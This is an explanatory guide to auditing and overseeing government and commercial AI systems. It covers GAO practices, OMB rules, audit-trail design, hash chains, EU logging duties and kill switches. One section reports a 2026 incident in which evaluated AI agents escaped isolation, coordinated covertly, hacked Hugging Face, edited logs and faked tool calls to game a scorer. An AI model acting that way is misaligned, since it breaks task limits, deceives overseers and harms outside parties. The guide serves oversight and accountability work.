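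| Effect | The model ran on faulty data for 19 days and raised 3,000 needless flags | Over six months, about 480 more good claims came under suspicion than at the validated rate |

Caseworkers upheld 36% of about 4,000 flags in six months, or about 1,440. At 48%, they would have upheld about 1,920, a difference of about 480.

The cause is usually the hardest element to get right, and the recommendation depends on it. If the auditor wrote that a change in claimants' behaviour caused the second finding, the agency would retrain the model and think the problem was solved. Nobody would then act on the next fall in accuracy either. Since the real cause is that nobody had to set a limit, she should recommend that the agency make a named official responsible for setting one and acting on it.

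A finding can also fail because it lacks an effect. If the agency had no written limit but had retested the model promptly in April, the auditor could still report the missing limit, but management would have good reason to treat it as minor.

### Access to a vendor's data and models

An agency that buys an AI system from a vendor may have almost no documents to give an auditor. GAO therefore says vendor contracts should provide enough access to data, models and parameters for oversight and auditing. Participants in a GAO forum wanted outside assessors to receive test results, change logs and a copy of the model or its code.

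The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets management rules for federal agencies. Its memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), tells agencies without such access to test in other ways. They can query the system and observe its outputs, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. The second method gives an auditor weak evidence because the vendor runs the test. OMB also encourages agencies to check that vendors have not trained their systems on the test data, which is hard to do once a vendor has the data.

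A companion memo, M-25-22, covers how agencies buy AI, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. In M-25-21, OMB already recommends that agencies keep sufficient rights to government data and to any improvements in it, such as cleaning and labelling, and suggests terms that prevent vendor lock-in.

The contract's access clause should name auditors as well as "the agency", because otherwise the vendor can argue that an outside auditor has no right to access. It should also bind subcontractors, because the company that sold the benefits model may have bought the language model inside it from someone else. The right of access should outlast the contract, since a claimant may appeal after the agency has changed vendors. A deadline for responses also helps, because without one a vendor could take five months to answer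 each request and still technically cooperate, though the audit would probably be over by then.

### Auditors who would review their own work

GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book, sets the rules on auditors' independence. According to GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards* (2024), its users include GAO's own staff, state and local auditors, and inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies. The 2024 edition replaces the one on which GAO based the AI framework and applies to performance audits beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

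The Yellow Book requires auditors to identify threats to their independence, judge how serious they are, and either reduce them to an acceptable level or turn down the work. These threats include a financial interest in the result, outside pressure, and self-review. Self-review is a threat when auditors have done other work for an agency and may not properly judge the results of that work.

Self-review is a particular danger with AI because few people can do the technical work, and agencies may turn to the same ones for advice and for audits. Suppose an auditor helped the benefits agency choose its 43% floor. A year later she has to judge whether the floor is appropriate, and criticizing it would embarrass her. If she only explained the options and a competent manager made the decision, her office can probably deal with the threat by having someone else audit that part. If her firm built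 the model, no such safeguard is enough, because under the Yellow Book outside auditors lose their independence if they design or develop an IT system that plays a significant role in the operations they audit.

An agency may also ask its future auditor for help in meeting the AI framework. The auditor can explain what practice 4.2 requires on drift without compromising her independence, but if she drafts the agency's drift limits, she will later be auditing her own work.

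### The 2024 audit of Homeland Security

GAO first tried the framework on the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), GAO director Candice Wright told Federal News Network. In 2022, DHS had published an inventory of 21 uses of AI, two of them in cybersecurity. Officials told GAO that one of these two wasn't AI. DHS had reviewed the entries before publication but hadn't confirmed that they were AI.

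That left one system to audit, a tool called Automated PII Detection. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, uses it to prevent unnecessary sharing of personal information. GAO selected 11 of the 31 practices that suited the tool and an early stage of AI adoption, and these covered all four principles.

In February 2024, GAO reported that the department had implemented four of the 11 practices fully and five others to varying degrees. The four were human supervision, specifications, compliance and stakeholder involvement, according to Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* (2024). The department had not implemented the other two practices, which were to document where the data used to develop the tool came from and to assess whether the data were reliable.

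GAO made eight recommendations, one about the inventory and seven about the tool. DHS agreed with all eight and had acted on them by January 2025, and GAO has closed them as implemented. CISA wrote a document on roles that makes its privacy office responsible for regularly reviewing the tool. It also adopted a monitoring plan that sets how often to run manual and automatic tests, and it now tracks the number of detections, the rate of false detections and the time each detection takes to process.

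Eight out of eight in eleven months is a good result, but showing that an agency has written a plan is easier than showing that the plan has improved anything. GAO reports that CISA now measures false detections but does not report how many there are. As evidence of the data's origins, GAO accepted a document describing how outside partners submit threat reports in a format the tool can read. Judging by GAO's summary, the document covers the data the tool receives in use more than the data its developers used to build it.

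The case also involved a fairly harmless tool, so it shows little about how an agency would respond if GAO criticised a system it relied on to make thousands of decisions a week.

In December 2024, GAO published a broader audit of 17 risk assessments that federal agencies had written on AI in critical infrastructure. GAO found gaps in how the agencies identified risks and evaluated their level. It recommended that DHS quickly update its guidance and template, and DHS agreed. GAO reviewed the written assessments and did not test how any one system was managed. On its AI topic page, GAO also suggests that the framework's practices could inform the Department of Veterans Affairs' use of AI, though this is advice rather than an audit finding.

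### What GAO can't do

GAO can't order an agency to do anything. It reports to Congress, recommends changes, and checks later whether the agency made them. *Priority Open Recommendations* (2024), GAO's letter to the Secretary of Homeland Security, reports that agencies across the government had implemented 75% of GAO's recommendations after four years. That share is high for nonbinding advice, but four years is a long time to wait for an agency to fix a faulty benefits model. If GAO recommended suspending the model and the agency refused, the model would keep running unless Congress, a court or someone in the executive branch intervened.

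### The duty to discontinue under M-25-21

For most federal agencies, the duty to stop an AI system comes from OMB's memo M-25-21 of 3 April 2025. M-25-21 defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including detecting fraud in government services and deciding whether someone stays eligible for benefits. If the benefits agency were federal, a model that suspended payments would clearly count as high-impact.

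The agency could argue that the restricted model isn't high-impact, since a caseworker now makes each decision. According to OMB, a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so the argument depends on whether the model's output is still a principal basis for the decision. An official would have to make the case in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, and the agency would have to publish a summary. An auditor can test the claim against the records. The agency has a reasonable case because caseworkers upheld only 36% of flags. If they had upheld 98% after two minutes each, the model would in effect have been making the decisions.

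High-impact systems need seven minimum practices: testing before launch, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a route for appeals, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. OMB gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document them. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely discontinue the AI function. Agencies must also have a plan to suspend high-impact AI that performs badly until they fix the problem, and must stop using it permanently if they can't adequately reduce the risks.

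The independent review is weaker than the duty to discontinue. As part of the impact assessment, OMB requires a review by someone in the agency who was not involved in developing the system. The reviewer's comments are included in the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk receives them before signing. But the reviewer can't block the launch and only has to be independent of the system's developers. A deputy in the payments division could do the review, even though the division wants the model. OMB also encourages agencies to let the official who answers for the programme's results accept the risk, so at the benefits agency the owner could supply both signatures.

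The same memo lets the Chief AI Officer waive one or more of the minimum practices for a specific system after a written risk assessment, if following them would increase the overall risks to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power, must confirm each waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it. These safeguards are stronger than those bank supervisors attached to temporary exceptions in SR 11-7, but they are weakened because OMB also makes the Chief AI Officer responsible for promoting the use of AI in the agency.

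Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the officer has certified them. Even then, the agency must follow the practices where practicable and let people opt out where possible. OMB gives no figures for scale or duration, so an auditor should look for pilots that may be too long or too large to qualify, such as one that has run for two years or covers half the country.

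The memo does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices. It also creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't sue under the memo alone to make the agency switch off a model that lacks an impact assessment. The agency documents its own compliance and reports to OMB, so an outside audit may be the first independent check.

This gives the auditor a reason to choose her criteria carefully. GAO's practices are voluntary, and a finding based on them supports only a recommendation. If she finds that a high-impact model never had an independent review, she can cite M-25-21 instead. The agency must then produce the review, point to a valid waiver or pilot certification, or discontinue the AI.

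### Checking documents and checking behaviour

The framework could be criticized for leading auditors to check an agency's documents more than its AI. At DHS, most of the proof of improvement that GAO accepted was new documents. GAO also sets no required level of performance, so an auditor could find every metric properly defined and recorded in a system that is wrong half the time.

GAO does provide for testing of components. Under practice 3.3, auditors run test cases through the models to check that the results are accurate and reproducible. Participants in the forum said that auditors might also feed a system large amounts of random data to see whether it crashes. But under practice 3.7, which covers the performance of the whole system, auditors only review the agency's own test records and interview its technical staff. It is strange to rely on paperwork here, because a good component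 can still do harm in a bad system. For example, the benefits model could produce accurate scores, but faulty software could then attach them to the wrong claimants.

Auditors have practical reasons for relying on documents. According to the INTOSAI Journal's *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability*, an article for government auditors, the framework lets non-experts ask the right questions about AI. They may still be unable to judge the answers. Reading the code takes time and skills that auditors often lack, and one participant in GAO's forum said that such an audit could take up to five years. The agency would probably have replaced the model by then.

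Documents also reveal failures that testing the model would not. An auditor could run a million claims through the benefits model without learning that nobody has the authority to switch it off. At DHS, testing would not have shown GAO that the agency had no record of where its data came from.

So the criticism is serious mainly where nobody has validated the system. If a competent validator has tested it, the auditor can concentrate on the controls and repeat a small part of the testing. At the benefits agency, she could take 40 of the 400 files behind the 48% figure and ask caseworkers from another office to decide them again. If they disagreed with the first group on two or three files, she could reasonably rely on the validator's work. If they disagreed on 15, the figure would be unreliable, however well the agency had documented it. If nobody had validated the system, she should report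 that as a finding and get someone to test it before saying how well it performs.

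## What the audit trail must record

When the benefits agency's model ran on a faulty income file from the tax office for 19 days in March, nobody clearly had the authority to switch it off. An official with that authority would still have needed to know what had gone wrong, which version of the model was running, who had approved it, how many other claims the error had affected, and what the agency could go back to if she stopped the model.

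METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, wants investigators to ask similar questions when AI agents misbehave. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants them to establish which models took part and under what conditions, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether it tried to deceive people. Investigators can answer these questions only if the organisation decided beforehand what to record.

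### From questions to records

| Question | Records that answer it |
|---|---|
| What happened? | Each decision with its time, inputs and output, what staff did next, and any alerts |
| Which version did it? | Identifiers for the code, model, instructions, threshold and data in use at that moment |
| Who approved that version? | Test results, the validator's report, the signed approval, and any conditions or exceptions |
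| Who else did it affect? | A link from every decision to the version and the data file behind it |
| What can the agency restore? | Working copies of earlier versions, the values before each change, and the date of the last successful test of a backup |

The development records should include every test run, not only the one in the builder's report. If a team reruns a test until the system scores 60%, a validator can find this out only if the earlier, lower scores are still on file.

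For each change, the agency needs a record of the old value, the new value, the reason, the reviewer and the time the change went live. This applies to changes in data and in a chatbot's written instructions (its prompt) as well as in code. In March, the change was in a file from another office. Nobody edited the benefits model, so a log of code edits would have been blank for all 19 days.

The decision record should hold the income figure the model received. A link to the claimant's file isn't enough, because the tax office may correct the file later, and a reviewer would then find the corrected income next to a score based on the original figure.

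The log should record caseworkers' decisions, whether they accept or reject a flag. It should also record how long each file was open, which helps an auditor distinguish a caseworker who read the file from one who clicked through it. For each alert, the log should show who received it, when they opened it, and what they decided, including a decision to do nothing. GAO asks for much of this in its practice 4.3, on traceability.

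### One flagged claim

The entry below is for one of the 3,000 claims the model flagged because of the faulty file. The tax office had sent yearly incomes instead of the monthly ones the model uses.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number and time | 48,211; 12 March 2026, 09:14:07 UTC |
| Claim | C-20417 (a separate table links this code to the claimant's name) |
| Model | Version 3.2, file fingerprint 6d1f…; flags claims that score 0.70 or more |
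| Approval | Validator's report dated 26 January; deputy head of the agency signed on 2 February |
| Permitted use | Choosing which files caseworkers read first; no automatic suspension |
| Inputs | Monthly income 14,400, from tax office file T-0309; one change of address in 12 months; household of three |
| Output | Score 0.83; flag |
| Alerts | Complaint 77 about file T-0309, open since 9 March, no decision yet |
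| Caseworker | No. 27 opened the file at 10:02 and rejected the flag at 10:47: "Income is the yearly figure" |
| Effect | Payment continues |
| Hash of the previous record | 2ac9… |
| Hash of this record | 4b7e… |

A reviewer who reads this can see what went wrong and that the agency had known about it for three days. She can search the log for T-0309 to find every other claim the model scored with the faulty file. She can then divide those incomes by 12, run version 3.2 again, and see which flags disappear. The rerun is possible only if the agency has kept version 3.2 in working order.

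In practice, the system would write the caseworker's decision and its effect as a later record that refers to number 48,211, because nobody should be able to reopen a finished record. The two hashes at the bottom help enforce this.

### Extra records for AI agents

If the agency replaces the model with a chatbot, running the case again may give a different answer, and the vendor may have withdrawn the version originally used. The log must therefore record the chatbot's full instructions, the documents it retrieved, and the text it produced.

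If the chatbot can also use software tools, the log should record the tool, the request, the response and any resulting change for every call. The payment system should keep its own record of the same event, because the chatbot's log could show a payment as restored when the payment system never restored it and the claimant still has no money.

The agency also needs to record what each agent had permission to do at the time, and who gave that permission. Refused attempts are worth recording too. An agent that has tried forty times to open a database without permission has done no harm yet, but somebody should probably investigate before it tries again.

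Every agent needs its own identity. If twenty agents share one login, the log may show that "the chatbot account" suspended a payment at 14:03, but not which of the twenty did it or on whose instructions.

The audit trail must record messages between agents, which are easy to forget because no human sends or receives them. Suppose one agent summarises a claimant's file but leaves out a doctor's letter, and a second agent recommends suspension based on that summary. The recommendation may be reasonable given the summary, but a reviewer who can't see the summary would look for the fault in the second agent instead of the first.

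### How a hash chain exposes altered records

The data team could hide the drop in the model's share of correct flags from 48% to 36% by changing about 480 rejections in the log to acceptances. A log that reveals such changes is worth having even if nobody suspects the team of making them.

The usual method uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

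When the system writes a new record, it adds the previous record's hash to the text, hashes the combined text and stores the result with the record. If *r* is a record, *h* its hash and H the hash function, then *h*ₙ = H(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁). Each hash therefore depends on every record before it.

Suppose the log contains three consecutive records and the data team edits the middle one. Real hashes are much longer than the ones shown here.

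| Record | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model flags the claim | 4b7e | 4b7e |
| 2. Caseworker rejects the flag (edited to "accepts") | 91d0 | 7f33 |
| 3. Payment continues | c25a | 08e6 |

If the team edits only the text of record 2, an auditor who recalculates its hash gets 7f33, which doesn't match the 91d0 in the log. If the team replaces that hash too, record 3 no longer matches. But a team that controls the whole log can recalculate every later hash in seconds, producing a consistent chain that contains a false record.

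So the agency also has to send the latest hash, c25a, to someone the builder doesn't control, such as the national audit office. The office stores the hash and the date, and doesn't need to see any claims. If an auditor later finds that the chain ends in 08e6, she knows someone has altered the log.

The same check exposes deleted, inserted or reordered records. It doesn't reveal their original contents, so the agency still needs a second copy of the log. The data team can also change records undetected until the agency sends the next hash. If the agency sends one each midnight, the team can rewrite that day's records at eleven in the evening. Sending a hash every hour reduces that window to an hour at most.

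A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If someone switches the logging program off for an afternoon, the chain will still be intact, but it will hold no record of what the model did in that time. The chain also can't reveal a record that was false from the start. To find missing events, the auditor has to compare the log with a separate source. If the payment system lists 310 suspensions in March and the log lists 304, six people lost their payments and the log doesn't show it.

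### Who holds the log

The data team needs to read the log to repair the model, but it has no good reason to edit or delete anything in it. Permission to do so could tempt the team to improve the figures, and would let an intruder who took over a team member's account erase the evidence. Read-only access also protects an honest team, which could not clear itself if a record went missing and only the team could have deleted it.

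The agency can arrange this by letting the model's software add records but not change them. The agency's records office could have the right to delete records, but only on a fixed schedule and with two people present. Switching off the logging should alert someone outside the data team.

When an agency buys a system from a vendor, the log may exist only on the vendor's computers. The agency should then ask for a continuously updated copy, since it may need the records most during a dispute with the vendor.

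### The EU's logging rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires logs for the systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits, so a benefits agency in the EU would have to follow the rules. The Act's "provider" is roughly the builder, and its "deployer" is roughly the owner.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be built so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise when a system presents a risk or has changed substantially, follow its performance after release, and monitor it in use. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must show at least the period of each use, the database searched, the input behind each match, and who verified the result.

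Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 gives deployers the same duty for the logs they control. Financial institutions keep theirs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

Six months would be far too short for the benefits agency, because a claimant may contest a suspension two years later. It would be safer for the agency to base the period on the deadline for appeals than to argue about what "suits the purpose". The Act makes providers keep technical documentation for ten years, so after the logs are gone, a court could still read how the model worked in general, but it might find nothing about the individual claimant.

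None of the three articles requires a hash chain or an outside custodian. A provider could comply with Article 19 while holding the only copy of its logs, with full power to edit them.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 for most of the uses the Act lists, including benefits. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

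The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been developing a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, and in 2025 they circulated a full draft for national bodies to vote on. An agency can borrow from a draft when it writes a contract, but it should name the edition, because the text can change before publication. Complying with a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance with the Act only once the European Commission has listed the standard for that purpose.

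### Privacy, storage and reading

A full log contains a second copy of very sensitive information, including incomes, addresses and illnesses. It also records how fast each caseworker works. The agency can reduce the privacy risk by using codes in place of names, restricting who can search the log, and recording every search.

Deletion is more awkward, because a hash chain is designed to expose it. The agency can keep the personal details in a separate store and put only a hash of them in the chain. It should calculate the hash with a long random number, so that nobody can recover a detail such as an income by trying every likely figure. When the retention period ends, the agency deletes the details and the random number. The hashes in the chain still match, but nobody can check those details any more.

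Storage is cheap for a model like this one. At 5 kilobytes a record, 200,000 claims a year take up one gigabyte. A chatbot that produced two megabytes of text per claim would need 400 gigabytes, which still fits on an ordinary hard disk. Reading the records costs far more, because at a minute each, 200,000 would take over 3,300 hours, the work of about two full-time staff. People will therefore read only samples and alerts.

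Even alerts go unread, as they did at the trading firm Knight Capital before its software failure in 2012. The agency should send each alert to a named person with a deadline, and count the ones that nobody opens.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test of records

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well agents can exploit software flaws, on tens of thousands of agents at once. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and prevent them from communicating with each other.

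The dates come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal OpenAI team observes agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have gained administrator rights on an internal server, and take it offline |
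| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about other activity on its own systems leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

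Nine days passed between the first break-in at Hugging Face and the discovery of who was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) drew on more than 17,000 recorded events to give a partial account of what happened, including the intruder's route and the credentials it had touched. But the company didn't yet know which model was behind the attack.

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from logs the agents had left on an outside server and matched those logs with its own.

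OpenAI didn't know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because the intruder had taken them. The name of an OpenAI server also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. Neither company could have made the connection as quickly from its own records alone, which is a good reason to log exact times and unambiguous identifiers that an outsider can match.

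OpenAI's disclosure came a day after it made the link. In a later update to that notice, OpenAI (2026) said that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, were conducting an outside assessment.

### What METR and Redwood could reconstruct

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and on a copy of the message board that the agents had improvised. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

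The messages were essential. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received tasks that traced back to it. OpenAI's original instructions told the agents to use one specific flaw in one target, so an investigator with only those instructions could not have explained why the agents were attacking another company.

The task records pointed to part of the cause. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents given a task they probably couldn't solve had looked for another way to pass.

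OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check whether these were enough, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Of the 15 messages about Hugging Face, they could trace only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. The company then supplied a much larger set of transcripts. When the investigators repeated the test with 100 new messages, they found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of most of the others.

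Any auditor who depends on records selected by the builder can copy this test. At the benefits agency, she could draw 100 suspensions from the payment system and look for each in the log. If she found all 100, she could be 95% confident that the log was missing no more than about 3% of all suspensions.

### What the records lacked

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent's run, but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it couldn't recover within the time and computing power available. Wijk and colleagues had to estimate them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. In an incident where the order of events matters, a timestamp on every action would have saved a lot of work.

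Other gaps were harder to fill. When the system reset an agent's computing environment, the most recent part of its transcript disappeared. The investigators put this loss at 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the message board, and some transcripts also broke off early. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know which one or why, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to learn how to stop such an attack.

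The copy of the message board has a weakness too, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the server that held the board. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but can't rule it out. If OpenAI had hash-chained the messages and stored the hashes elsewhere, the researchers could have checked.

Many agents tried to tamper with their own records because they believed an automatic scorer would read them. Some edited the log files they could reach. This did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately, as many of the agents had guessed. These attempts show fairly directly why the system under review should not hold the log.

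But at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool calls that agents had faked, so the transcript showed one command or result when something else had happened. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. A hash chain would not have exposed them, because the entries were already false when the system recorded them. OpenAI claims in its own report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the 7% unless those logs differ from the transcripts it gave the investigators, and neither report makes clear whether they do.

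### Written reasoning as evidence

The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes for itself while working on a task. These changed the explanation of the agents' motive. Hugging Face had inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. About 60% seemed to be looking mainly for information on how the scorer worked, and about 30% seemed to be looking mainly for solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

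The reasoning also showed that agents often knew they were exceeding their task, which a log of actions alone would not have established. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

A chain of thought can be sincere and still wrong. The agents spent days trying to fool a scorer they thought would check their methods, but OpenAI had set up no such check. Reasoning can also be incomplete. The investigators found very little reasoning about deceiving humans, but they warn that their searches could have missed rare or well-hidden cases. Models' reasoning may also become less candid if they come to expect reviewers to read it.

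A reviewer can treat a chain of thought the way an auditor treats testimony, as a good lead that needs support from other evidence. Suppose the benefits chatbot writes that it recommends suspension because the claimant moved three times. The validator can remove two of the moves from the file and rerun it several times. If the chatbot still recommends suspension, the moves were probably not the deciding reason.

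### Too much to read, and alerts that changed nothing

Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyse them. This used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI in six days, or roughly $300 per transcript. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, while the published report has 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

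The AI analysts were unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and an early search for deception missed the faked tool calls. The analysts also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them. An auditor who can choose the model should use one from a different developer, and have people check a random sample of its findings.

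Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack data with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an open model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house, and finished in hours what it says would usually have taken days. It advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

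OpenAI has since begun monitoring agents' reasoning, and says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this estimate with hindsight, and the outside investigators had no mandate to check it. The estimate also assumes that the team would have acted on the alert, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed, or failed to act on, several earlier signs.

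On 27 June, responders had already traced an alert to the right evaluation and knew that agents were using a server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI's report doesn't give their reasons or state whether they knew what colleagues had observed a month earlier, so an outsider can't tell whether they lacked information, authority or a clear rule for when to stop.

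## Halting a system and restarting it

On-call staff like OpenAI's have less to decide under pressure if their organisation decides in advance what triggers a halt, who orders it, how that person cuts the system off, who does the system's work in the meantime, and what must be true before it restarts.

### The parts of a halt

Management sets in advance the figure or event that triggers a halt, just as it sets the accuracy required at validation. The benefits agency had no such figure when its model's accuracy fell in April. Alerts alone are not enough. OpenAI warns in *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, that setting up an alert does not turn on automatic stopping.

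One named official, or her deputy, must be able to order a halt without anyone else's approval. The agency's AI board meets every three months, too rarely to respond quickly when a faulty income file arrives. SR 11-7 gave a bank's control staff the power to restrict a model, and the agency could likewise let someone outside the payments division order a halt. The official can rarely be sure of the cause at the start of an incident, so she will act early only if a mistaken halt won't damage her career.

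She also needs a switch that works whatever the system does. If the agency withdraws the model's permission to write to the payment system, flags can no longer suspend payments. An AI model may act against an instruction to stop, so the switch has to be outside its control. The agency should test the switch a few times a year, because otherwise it may not find out that the switch is broken until an emergency.

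During a halt, the agency needs another way to screen claims. Caseworkers can't read all 200,000, because at 45 minutes each that would occupy more than ninety people for a year. They could read only the claims picked out by a checklist of five simple rules, and the agency could pay the rest without review. The agency also needs a plan for payments that the model has already suspended, perhaps restoring them all until a caseworker has read each file.

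An AI agent may stop halfway through a task, with some records changed and others not. OpenAI's guide tells developers not to retry the blocked work automatically. It tells them to keep the records and have the person responsible compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do.

Someone other than the builder should agree the conditions for restart, preferably before anything goes wrong, because the data team will want its model back and will tend to trust its own repair. The agency might require that the team has found the cause, that the validator has tested the repaired model on claims that arrived after the fault, and that the people affected have received their money. It could also restart the model in stages, with a caseworker confirming every flag for the first two weeks.

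### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million because its software sent millions of unintended orders to the market, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying its findings.

The software, called SMARS, split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. Its servers still held an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the count to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg.

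In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange retail-investor programme due to begin on 1 August. The code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, which Knight intended to delete. From 27 July, Knight's staff installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required one to.

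At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Staff had presumably learned that such emails could wait, though in hindsight these look like obvious warnings.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes, and Knight lost an average of roughly $10 million a minute. Knight ended up with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion in shares bought and about $3.15 billion in shares sold.

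Senior staff saw the positions building up as soon as the market opened. The account holding them had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen did not display limits, raised no alerts and could not block orders. Knight left the problem mainly to its technology team, who looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Customer orders then set off Power Peg on those servers too.

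Knight's team tried to repair the system by undoing the latest change while it was still connected and losing $10 million a minute. This is a sensible way to repair software, and it might have worked if the fault had been in the new code. If the team had disconnected the system first, a wrong guess would only have delayed the repair. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

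Knight already had automatic stops in one of its trading groups, where some strategies shut down when their losses passed a limit. It also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the controls on that desk's system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, including its procedures for responding to incidents.

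### What trading rules require

The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, had applied to Knight for about a year. It requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits before they reach the market. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive had instead signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply, and the SEC did not accept this as equivalent.

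The EU explicitly requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch. Under *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Without that information, the firm could stop one faulty algorithm only by cancelling all its orders. Compliance staff must at all times have direct access to the kill switch or to the people who can use it.

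The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have their own kill switch. A venue must be able to cancel a member's orders when the member asks and is technically unable to cancel them itself, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or when the venue or a regulator has suspended trading. In the benefits example, the people who run the payment system could have a similar power to reject the model's instructions.

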